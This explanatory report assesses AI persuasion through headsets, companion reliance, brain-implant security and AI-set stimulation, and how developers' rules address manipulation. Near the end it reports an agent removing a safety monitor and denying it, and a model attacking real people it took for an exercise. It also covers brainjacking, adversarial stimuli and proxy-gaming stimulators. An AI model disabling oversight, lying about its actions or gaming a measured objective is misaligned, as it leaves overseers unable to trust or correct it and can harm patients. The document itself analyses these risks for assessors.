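An AI that talks to a headset wearer can influence decisions through ordinary arguments alone. Researchers have measured the effect of such arguments on tens of thousands of people, nearly all of them typing at an ordinary screen. An assessor therefore has to judge how much of that effect would carry over to a headset, and whether it would increase if the AI could read the wearer's reactions.

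### What the largest experiments measured

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 AI models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points further than a control group, while models told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points further. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

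Several of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions by about 14 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8, even though they had helped choose the issues and had prepared for them. In a fundraising test, people could donate from a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

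Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. When held to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

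An AI would probably lose some of this advantage in speech. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. But a headset can also display text, and even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a trained debater. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text and list spoken conversation as a subject for future research.

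The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading gives voters time to reconsider, but it doesn't help shoppers who have already paid.

A change in someone's opinion is also a poor predictor of what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. In one of its studies, giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst way to get them to sign a petition.

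An assessor also can't judge persuasion just by counting manipulative phrases in a transcript. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told it either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, or to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such tactics when the model was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two sets of instructions changed people's beliefs or actions.

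The tactics did make some difference in conversations about investments and food supplements. Results from India differed significantly from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a product tested in one country may need to be tested again in others.

### How much comes from adapting to the person

According to Rosenberg, AI persuasion becomes especially dangerous when a system adapts to someone in real time. He compares such a system to a salesperson, who does better by talking with customers than by handing them a brochure. The 2025 experiments lend this comparison some support, since a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But adaptation may not explain the whole gap. A conversation can answer the person's own objections, but it usually also contains more information than a short message.

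Giving the AI more facts about the person made it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. All three used participants' initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and two also used details such as age and political party. On average, the methods added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the effect of simply instructing the AI to persuade. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

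A well-known experiment seems to point the other way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied debates involving 900 people. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant, according to their 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. But the fact that only one lead was significant doesn't prove that the information made the difference. That requires directly comparing GPT-4 with and without the information, as the much larger 2025 experiments do for other models.

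The strength of a person's opinion may matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier research in which personalisation worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong personal ones. Many purchases involve weak preferences, so the small effect of personalisation on political views may understate its effect on shoppers.

One technique in the 2025 experiments came closer to Rosenberg's feedback loop. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. The technique used only the words of the conversation and no sensors, so an ordinary chatbot could do the same.

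### What a headset adds

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested persuasion by a chatbot in a VR headset with a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Each of 24 people had four conversations in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the software gave the chatbot measurements of the person's heart rate and pupils at every turn, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone without mentioning the signals. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations, and participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

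When the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

After the researchers revealed the sensing, persuasiveness ratings fell and the gap between the two versions shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But there was no clear sign that opinions moved any less. One participant who knew about the sensing "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Telling wearers about a sensor may therefore do little to protect them. The researchers always revealed the sensing at the midpoint, though, so tiredness or practice might also explain the lower ratings.

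The result is striking, but the study was small. Sensing increased the average shift on the seven-point scale by 0.57 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 1.07. The study also doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's feelings correctly. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, a style that might be more persuasive whatever the listener feels.

In a preliminary test, judges rarely noticed any adaptation when the chatbot had the instructions but no measurements, so the measurements evidently changed what it wrote. But random numbers might have had the same effect. To find out, the researchers would have needed to give the chatbot the same instructions with another person's measurements.

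Wei and colleagues also left out virtual characters, because people respond socially to a face or body, which would have complicated the comparison. A commercial product might well include one. Rosenberg expects shops and restaurants to use AI characters as sales staff. He describes a short film in which a husband, wife and son in AI glasses each see a different waiter, designed to suit that person.

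It is unclear how much a face or body would add to an AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive listening on a video call made no difference. Wei and colleagues describe recent experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

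A character could also influence someone without arguing. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) describes a Meta Quest 3 system in which a virtual dog on the real floor turns towards a real waste bin. But there seems to be no large controlled experiment that compares an AI character in a headset with the same AI in text and measures what people then do.

The evidence on faces that resemble the viewer's own is much older. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) subtly blended politicians' faces with those of more than 1,000 American voters. In three studies, voters based their decisions partly on the resemblance.

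Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* calls the effect moderate and says party and policy mattered more. The effect appeared only with unfamiliar candidates. A virtual shop assistant is a stranger with no party, so resemblance might matter more. But this evidence comes from pictures of candidates, and no experiment seems to have tested a talking AI character with some of the wearer's features. There also seems to be no controlled test of an AI that chooses its arguments by watching the listener's gaze or facial expression, as Rosenberg's system does in the coffeehouse.

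### Persuasion outside the laboratory

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to have a persuasive conversation, which guarantees that one takes place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the topic has to come up on its own. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters in three American states used for four weeks before the experiment began.

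For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point with secret persuasion, which could be chance, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

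The subject seldom came up. Four in ten participants in the secret-persuasion group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When it did come up, the chatbot's remarks on it had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but they were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

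These results are good evidence that an assistant could not easily change its users' politics without their noticing. They are less reassuring about purchases. A chatbot has to wait for somebody to mention the economy, whereas glasses with a camera can detect that the wearer is standing outside a shoe shop. A sponsor also needs to persuade the wearer only once to make a sale. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a restrained instruction and did not train it to persuade, though they say such training could have made it more effective.

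Rosenberg may still be right about live adaptation, but the evidence here on bodily signals comes from 24 people. An assessor should treat a large effect as unproven and test the product in question.

### Emotional reliance

An AI companion might gain influence because people want its company, even if its arguments are no better than anyone else's. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* presents AISI research in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Attachment was strongest when the AI made moderate efforts to build a relationship, so users may not find it hardest to leave the companion that tries the most.

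Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* reports on AISI's study of a large online community devoted to AI companions. When the chatbots stopped working, some users described "symptoms of withdrawal", including anxiety, poor sleep and neglected responsibilities. These accounts are self-reported, and people who post in such a community are probably more attached to their companions than most users. The accounts still suggest that a company should consider how switching off a companion or changing its personality affects users.

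Deleting a companion chatbot's memory may not prevent attachment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them, though personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice.

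None of these studies tested companions in a headset. Wearers might grow more attached to a character that seems to sit in the same room, or the discomfort of the headset might keep their visits short. A companion could also discourage the wearer from leaving, for example by sounding hurt when they say goodbye. To test for this, an assessor can ask volunteers beforehand how long they want to stay, then measure how much longer they actually stay and how much time passes between their first goodbye and taking the headset off.

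### Comparing choices with adaptation on and off

Some developers now mention manipulation in their published rules for models, but an assessor still needs to measure what a product does to people. The most direct way is to compare users' choices with adaptation on and off. Volunteers should first tell the assessor what they want, and the product should not receive their answers. Without those answers, the assessor would find it hard to interpret a difference between the two versions, because adaptation can also help people get what they want. For example, a shopping assistant that detects confusion and explains shoe sizes again may help someone buy a pair that fits.

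Suppose a pair of glasses has a shopping assistant that adjusts its sales talk to the wearer's pupil size and heart rate. Volunteers who need running shoes write down what they are looking for and the most they want to pay. The assessor then randomly assigns each volunteer to one of three versions of the assistant and lets them shop with real money. The table uses invented percentages to show how to read the result.

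| Version | Signals the assistant receives | Instructions to adapt | Buyers who kept to their limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | No | 70% |
| On | The wearer's own | Yes | 62% |
| Borrowed signals | Another person's | Yes | 62% |

Eight more buyers in every hundred exceed their own limit when adaptation is on than when it is off. The increase is the same with borrowed signals, so the instructions are probably the cause, and removing the sensors would not help much. If buyers with borrowed signals had kept to their limits as often as those with adaptation off, the wearer's own signals would be the likely cause, and the company could solve the problem by withholding them.

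The off version must remove both the signals and the instructions for using them, as Wei and colleagues recommend. They also propose a log of which signals the model received, when it received them and which instructions were active. The assessor can use such a log to check that "off" really means off. Comparing the on and off versions with an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about this many people in each:

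(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.38) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 550

Showing that two versions have nearly the same effect would take more.

Satisfaction scores can't replace this comparison. In the experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that adapted to people's circumstances changed their decisions, but they rated it about the same as other people rated a version that didn't adapt. They did report feeling more influenced, so the assessor should ask about that separately.

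A session in a test shop also can't show how often the assistant would try to sell something in daily life. To measure that, the assessor should have some volunteers use the glasses at home for several weeks, without paying them to have particular conversations, and record how often the assistant brings up a sponsor's product and what the volunteers buy.

Some buyers will exceed their limit for a good reason, such as learning from the assistant that the cheaper shoes have no grip on wet paths. Afterwards, the assessor should show each buyer which signals the assistant used and what it said in response, then offer a full refund. If many more buyers return their shoes after using the assistant with adaptation on than with it off, the adaptation's influence probably depended on buyers not knowing how it worked.

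## Assessing brain-computer interfaces and implanted stimulators

Someone who depends on a brain implant to speak or to control a tremor cannot give it up as easily as someone who distrusts a shopping assistant can take off their glasses. An assessor therefore has to ask what happens if the implant does the wrong thing and what happens if it stops working.

### Reading, stimulating or both

Far more people have implants that stimulate the brain, which can change how they move or feel, than implants that only read brain signals, though news coverage is mostly about the latter. According to an April 2026 report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, summarised in k4i's *Neural Implants*, fewer than 70 people worldwide had used a BCI that decodes their brain signals, a figure that must leave out consumer headsets. More than 200,000 had received deep brain stimulators for conditions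 such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy.

Other counts of decoding implants are higher. BCI Intel, an unofficial tracker, estimated about 100 users in early 2026, and The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people* reports about 150. The counts use different definitions and dates, so the true number is uncertain. By any of these counts, stimulators outnumber decoding implants by more than a thousand to one.

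Some implants both record brain activity and stimulate the brain. NeuroPace's RNS System, which BCI Intel says more than 8,000 patients have, detects signs of a seizure and responds with pulses. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient who controlled a computer through an implant that was also stimulating his brain to help him recover movement. The head of CorTec, which makes the implant, said that to the company's knowledge this was the first documented case of one device doing both. An assessor should therefore classify an implant by what its hardware can do. If a device sold for controlling a computer contains circuits that can stimulate the brain, the company should show that software can't switch them on.

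Several trials of implants that read brain activity were under way in 2026. On 25 November, Neuralink announced that the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, had approved the company's first pivotal trial, which is meant to supply the main evidence for permission to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company counted more than 30 participants in its work so far. The new trial may accept people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

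Paradromics announced in September that the first participant in its early feasibility study had used its implant to talk with her grandchildren on the phone. In October, the FDA let Paradromics recruit participants from across the United States.

Synchron, whose electrodes reach the brain through a vein in the neck, had less success. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the company paused enrolment in three countries on 12 November because of performance problems with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics. Synchron had found no safety problem, and the FDA had not ordered the pause. Only ten people had received the earlier version, one of them for more than five years. Live in the Future's *$1.5 Billion and 10 Years Produced 30 Brain Implant Patients* reports that China had approved a BCI for commercial use in March.

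Small studies of implanted brain-computer interfaces provide little evidence about their safety. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that studies often have few participants, sometimes count the same people twice and follow them for too short a time. Tu treats stimulation as an exposure that adds to the risks of the implant itself, and warns against calling any design generally safe.

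### From "neurosecurity" to "brainjacking"

Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno named the security problem in their 2009 article *Neurosecurity*. The term means protecting neural devices, and through them the user's brain, from people who would misuse the devices.

In 2012, Martinovic and colleagues showed that a headset that records EEG from the scalp could leak private information. They used the P300, a change in the signal about 300 milliseconds after someone sees something that matters to them. An app that chooses which pictures users see and receives their EEG can learn about them without asking them anything. *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity*, which López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and Martínez Pérez first released as a preprint in 2021, covers the 2012 work in its review of earlier research.

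Such an app does not need to break into the headset. López Bernal and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found most programming interfaces for BCI apps gave each app complete access to the recorded data. A safer system would give the app only the result it needs, such as the chosen letter.

*Brainjacking*, a 2016 paper by Pycroft and colleagues, drew attention to implanted stimulators. The title is their word for taking unauthorised control of a brain implant. Published weaknesses make the idea plausible. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 2020 survey of seven devices, including ones from Medtronic, NeuroPace and Neuralink. None of the seven encrypted its data. The paper describes them as leading products on the market, although several seem to be research designs. The researchers who conducted the survey were also presenting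 their own design, which did include encryption, so they had a reason to emphasise the gap.

Missing encryption mainly lets outsiders read data. False commands are a risk when the implant doesn't check who sent them, and Schroder and colleagues write that older medical devices are designed as if anyone with access is authorised.

Researchers have demonstrated remote attacks on other medical devices, including an insulin pump in 2011. But there seems to be no documented attack on a patient through a brain implant or neurostimulator. Neither Schroder and colleagues nor López Bernal and colleagues cite one. This is only modestly reassuring, because a patient whose tremor suddenly returned would probably blame the disease or the battery, and an older implant may have no record that could reveal an attack.

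### A hypothetical patient and a simulated mouse

Schroder and colleagues built a threat model, a systematic list of the ways an attacker could reach a device, for a hypothetical average patient with a modern wireless implant. An attacker might have physical access to the implant, use something connected to it such as the patient's phone, work from the same network, or operate over the internet.

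They conclude that brain implants are at less risk from physical attack than from remote attack. This ranking is largely an assumption, because they decided at the start to examine physical access less deeply, since implants are normally out of reach inside the body. That makes sense for the implant, but the phone that controls it is easy to steal.

According to its abstract, the paper predicts how likely each category of threat is, but its tables contain no probabilities. They list seven possible consequences, from stolen data to unwanted movement and altered speech, and mark all seven as made worse by AI. An assessor can use the list to check whether a company has considered each consequence, but not to decide which to deal with first.

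Schroder and colleagues also warn of a breach that affects millions of BCI users at once. Perhaps 150 people use decoding implants now, so a breach of that size could happen only if the market grew much larger. A flaw in a widely used deep brain stimulator could already affect far more than 150 people.

López Bernal and colleagues simulated all eight attacks in *Eight Reasons* on a computer. They trained a neural network to find a mouse's way out of a maze, then used the network's connections to wire together 276 simulated brain cells representing part of the mouse's visual cortex. The attacks stimulated cells, suppressed them or did both. For each attack, the researchers counted how often the cells fired and compared the count with that from a run without an attack.

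In the early part of the maze, the most disruptive attack reduced firing by almost 12%. Near the end, the largest reduction was about 9% and came from a different attack. Interfering with some cells therefore affected the others.

The simulation can't show what a person would feel or do. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and constantly changes its connections, while the simulated network's connections were fixed. Nobody knows which symptom, if any, a 12% drop in firing would correspond to. López Bernal and colleagues suggest that attacks using stimulation could imitate or worsen conditions with too much brain activity, such as epilepsy. But in this network, the attack that stimulated cells reduced overall firing by 9%.

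The simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls individual cells, so it is no evidence that anyone could gain such control with a real implant. López Bernal and colleagues call for tests on more realistic networks and in living animals.

### When an AI decides what the user meant

A speech decoder produces words through a series of estimates. Electrodes record activity in brain areas that control the mouth and throat, a model estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and software typically picks the most plausible words to match those sounds. The benefits can be large. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has ALS and had lost his speech, can now talk through his implant for twelve hours at a stretch.

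The Executive Brief reports that the team at the University of California, Davis, has given Harrell's system a privacy mode and a profanity filter that keeps him from accidentally swearing in front of his daughter. The filter helps him, but it also shows how easily software can change what somebody says. If a company chose the forbidden words and the user couldn't switch the filter off, it would be censorship.

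Even an accurate decoder makes errors that matter. Suppose one gets 98% of words right and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that a ten-word sentence contains no mistake is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one sentence in five would then contain an error. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" can turn a refusal into consent. A language model may reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to spot, because it tends to replace a garbled word with one that fits the sentence. Relatives may also be less inclined to question the output if they hear it in the patient's own voice. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink's VOICE trial used a patient's voice from before the illness, though peer-reviewed data were still pending.

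Accuracy also becomes harder to measure as people use decoders to say what they choose. When participants copy a given sentence, researchers know what the output should be. Paradromics' participant chose her own words on the phone, so only she knew whether the decoder had them right. A tired user may also let a small mistake pass rather than correct it.

An AI could also influence users by suggesting whole replies. Huxiu reports that Synchron has used OpenAI's models to expand the ways people can interact through its implant. If accepting a suggestion takes a second and spelling out a different answer takes a minute, users will sometimes accept one that is only close to what they meant. The AI could therefore make someone sound more cheerful or agreeable than they are, even if the system reads every brain signal correctly.

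What the user sees can also affect the decoder. Schroder and colleagues cite research on "adversarial stimuli", changes to a person's surroundings that make a BCI produce the wrong output. They call adversarial attacks on machine learning the primary risk to BCIs for now. Adversarial stimuli require no access to the implant, so an AI that generates the user's display would be well placed to cause the same errors, deliberately or not. An assessor should therefore test the display and the decoder together. Using EEG to choose images that influence the user is a separate problem.

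To test a speech decoder, the assessor can ask users to review a recorded conversation soon afterwards and mark every sentence that didn't express what they meant. The assessor should separately count the sentences that expressed the opposite. Repeating the test without the language model or its suggestions would show how much they affect the results. Before a payment or a medical decision, the user should confirm the choice without the decoder, for example by answering a carer's question with an eye movement.

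### When an AI sets the treatment

In closed-loop stimulation, the device measures the patient's condition and adjusts its pulses in response. This is a feedback loop like the one Rosenberg describes, except that it acts on the brain directly instead of through persuasion. It can also improve treatment by stimulating only when the patient needs it.

The danger lies in the AI's objective. Suppose an AI adjusts a stimulator for Parkinson's disease to minimise tremor, as measured by a sensor on the patient's wrist. It finds a setting that almost eliminates the tremor but slurs the patient's speech. The sensor can't detect slurred speech, so the treatment is a success by the AI's measure. The patient is harmed even though nobody has attacked the device and every command came from an authorised source.

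Effects on mood are even harder to assess. If an AI adjusts a depression treatment to raise the patient's own ratings, the stimulation may change the state of mind in which the patient gives them. Someone who feels elated might rate the treatment highly while their family is alarmed. The rough test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if fully disclosed, but it doesn't help much here because electrical pulses work even on people who know all about them. Patients therefore need to agree in advance on what the treatment is for and which changes in themselves they would not accept.

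These examples are inferences from how such loops work. The 2026 trials described above mainly concern reading brain activity and provide little evidence about how an AI would manage stimulation over months or years.

An assessor can compare the AI's settings with the last fixed setting a clinician approved. Patients would spend some weeks on each, in random order and without knowing which was active. Clinicians and relatives would rate speech, sleep, mood and judgement, including things the AI doesn't measure. A fixed setting is a better comparison than no stimulation, because switching the device off could bring back the symptoms it treats.

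### Safeguards in the implant and around it

The most dependable limit on stimulation is one inside the implant that no outside software can raise. Suppose a maker builds an implant with a strength scale of 0 to 10 that it can't exceed, and a clinician limits a patient to between 3 and 5. If the AI sends a command for 7, the implant rejects it, whether the command results from a mistake, a bad goal or an intruder on the patient's phone. The maker should also limit how quickly the strength can change.

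The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance for companies that submit devices for review, recommends checking that incoming data fall within safe limits where appropriate, and protecting critical settings such as energy output. An AI could still choose the wrong setting within those limits, so they reduce the harm but don't guarantee good treatment.

Authentication means checking who sent a command and whether anyone altered it on the way. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that the device do this itself with strong cryptography and reject old commands that someone copies and resends. The FDA cites neurostimulators as an example of devices where false data on the link to a clinician's equipment could harm a patient. It also advises giving each user only the access their role requires. Schroder and colleagues similarly propose separate logins for viewing data and changing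 settings. An AI that writes reports for the doctor would need only the viewing login.

Strict checks can hinder a doctor at an unfamiliar hospital who has to adjust the implant in an emergency. One solution is to rely on physical closeness. The FDA describes equipment that gains extra privileges through a short-range signal that a device transmitting by ordinary radio can't imitate. It also recommends requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, for commands that could do harm. An AI can't press a switch, so this is one of the few safeguards in the FDA's guidance that would restrain even an AI with a valid login.

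Implants need software updates because they stay in the body for so long. Schroder and colleagues give a design life of 12 to 15 years and want companies to deliver updates without surgery. The implant should check each update during download, transfer and installation, and return to a working version if something fails. The FDA warns that attackers can exploit older versions, so a company should allow a return to an older version only when safety requires it, and should keep a record.

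Patients should also be able to turn off the wireless connection, as Schroder and colleagues recommend, since an implant needs it only to transfer data or change settings. This may not suit every design, because a user whose speech decoder runs on an outside computer can't speak through the implant while the connection is off.

A separate safeguard is a control that turns off the treatment itself. It should work without the AI, the phone or the internet, and a patient with tremor or paralysis must be able to operate it, with a carer's help if necessary. Where a sudden stop would be dangerous, the control should instead return the implant to a fixed setting that the clinician has approved. A speech decoder should have an equivalent mute control, and its user should have another way to communicate.

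| Safeguard | Against an outside attacker | Against an authorised AI that makes a mistake or has the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits in the implant | Restrict what a false command can do | Restrict the harm, but not poor choices within the limits |
| Authentication | Blocks strangers' commands | Helps only if the AI's login excludes risky settings |
| Checked updates | Block altered software | Let the company correct a bad model, or install one |
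| Wireless switch | Closes the remote route | Stops an AI on a phone or server, but not one in the implant |
| Patient-held off control | Works if the patient notices the attack | Works if the patient notices and still wants to stop |

The last row has a weakness in both columns, because stimulation that changes mood or judgement may stop the patient from wanting to use the control. A relative or clinician should therefore be able to ask for a review, and the implant should keep a settings log that the AI can't edit.

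### What the FDA's guidance requires

The FDA's guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, is mostly advice. It replaced a June 2025 edition, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the revisions included changes to match the agency's new quality-management rules. The new date therefore doesn't mean the FDA rethought the security of brain implants.

Some of what it describes is binding under section 524B of the main US law on medical devices. That section applies to a "cyber device", one with software, an ability to connect to the internet and features that a cyberattack could exploit. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, including Bluetooth, a USB port and the magnetic link that some implants use to communicate with a clinician's equipment, so few modern stimulators would fall outside the definition.

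A company that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of its software components. The company must provide patches on a regular schedule and fix critical flaws as soon as possible.

Applying to sell a device triggers these duties, but applying for permission to run a trial isn't on the list of applications that do. The guidance makes separate recommendations for trials, but its binding requirements may not yet cover the implants that Neuralink and Paradromics are testing. The assessor of a trial should therefore ask for the same documents even if the law doesn't require them. Many people also have stimulators designed before the requirements existed, and some older medical devices can't be updated.

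The guidance generally doesn't count a loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety. An implant could therefore meet its recommendations and still send brain recordings to more companies than the patient expects. That sharing is a matter for privacy and neural-data laws.

The most important gap for AI is in how changes to the model are reviewed. The FDA lists algorithm changes among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, provided the software's structure and connections stay the same. This is reasonable for keeping intruders out, but a company could retrain a decoder to produce output at lower confidence, or give a stimulator a new goal, without changing any connection. The FDA can still examine such a change for safety and effectiveness, but a security review alone might miss it. The assessor should ask the company to repeat its tests of meaning and treatment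 before each new version of the model reaches patients.

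## Choosing where to enforce each limit

Retraining an AI doesn't change the fixed limits inside an implant, because those limits are separate from the AI. A headset maker can also choose where to enforce a limit, whether through the AI's training and rules, in the app, in the operating system or in the hardware.

| Place | Information available there | What a limit there can stop | Who could switch it off |
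|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's training and rules | The conversation, the task and often the reason for an output | Outputs that the model recognises as harmful | The AI company; sometimes a developer or user, by instruction; an attacker, with planted text |
| The app | Its own content and records, such as a timetable | Outputs outside a fixed set, or ones that contradict the records | The app's developer, or anyone who breaks into the app |
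| The operating system | The finished picture, sensor data, settings and every app's requests | Flashing, covered signs, access to sensors and settings | The platform company; sometimes the wearer; an attacker who finds a flaw in the system |
| The hardware | Very little, such as a distance or the position of a switch | A few physical extremes | The manufacturer, or someone who opens the device |

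The parts of the system with the most information are also the easiest to tamper with. A circuit that limits brightness has no data on whether a lift is out of order. An AI may have that data, but a badly chosen reward or a planted instruction could lead it to tell the traveller that the lift is working. A sensible rule is to enforce each limit in the hardest part to change that still has the information needed to apply it.

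### What developers' rules say about manipulation

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on 29 October 2026. That edition is based on five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

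The firmest statement on manipulation is in an older document, the 2025 *Model Spec*, where OpenAI promised not to allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this promise unchanged in the new edition. The promise applies to every product built on the models, but it leaves open whether slightly brightening the aisles with expensive goods would count as manipulation.

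The Spec also ranks instructions. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Next are rules that only OpenAI can change, then instructions from developers who build apps on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. If a railway company, as a developer, told its assistant to lead travellers past certain shops, the model should generally do so unless that broke a higher rule. OpenAI wants models to follow this chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result.

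Under a new root rule that is directly relevant to headsets, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Claude Mythos 5 failed to do this when it attacked real people it took to be part of an exercise. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, since the direct ones matter at least as much.

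Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, lets Claude influence people with evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases. It treats it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. This is close to the rough test of whether an influence would still work if the person saw how it was done. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not turn it against those users' basic interests.

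Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models is mainly about human control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) says the 37-page draft should guide the development of models from 2027. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), a model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. For instance, if a headset blocked a label that an assistant was trying to display, an assistant following the draft would give up on the label rather than try to get around the block. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it does not yet restrain any model.

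Microsoft deals with manipulation in a separate code for customers who build on its AI. The code forbids them to deceive people. It also forbids them to use subliminal techniques, such as visual or auditory signals "beyond a normal person's range of perception", with the intent to manipulate people. The false signs and virtual boxes that misled people in experiments were in plain view, so only the ban on deception could cover them. The ban on subliminal techniques also requires intent, so it leaves out a model that learns to use a manipulative display because the display gets results.

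Models do not always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Anthropic's models did best, with one averaging 84% on the company's constitution of the time. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The scores are a poor way to compare companies, because the models are long out of date and each company's rulebook sets its own standard. But models still fall short. In October 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

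### Why an AI should not be the only check on itself

A week before that announcement, according to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A monitor that an AI can disable works only as long as the AI leaves it alone, and the AI's own account of what happened may be false. The monitor and its log should therefore be kept on a system the AI can't write to.

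Honest mistakes are a problem too, because a model that checks its own labels may repeat the misreading that produced them. Suppose an AI draws a dangerous label once in 10,000 times, and a separate check misses one dangerous label in 20. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous label reaches the wearer this often:

1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/200,000

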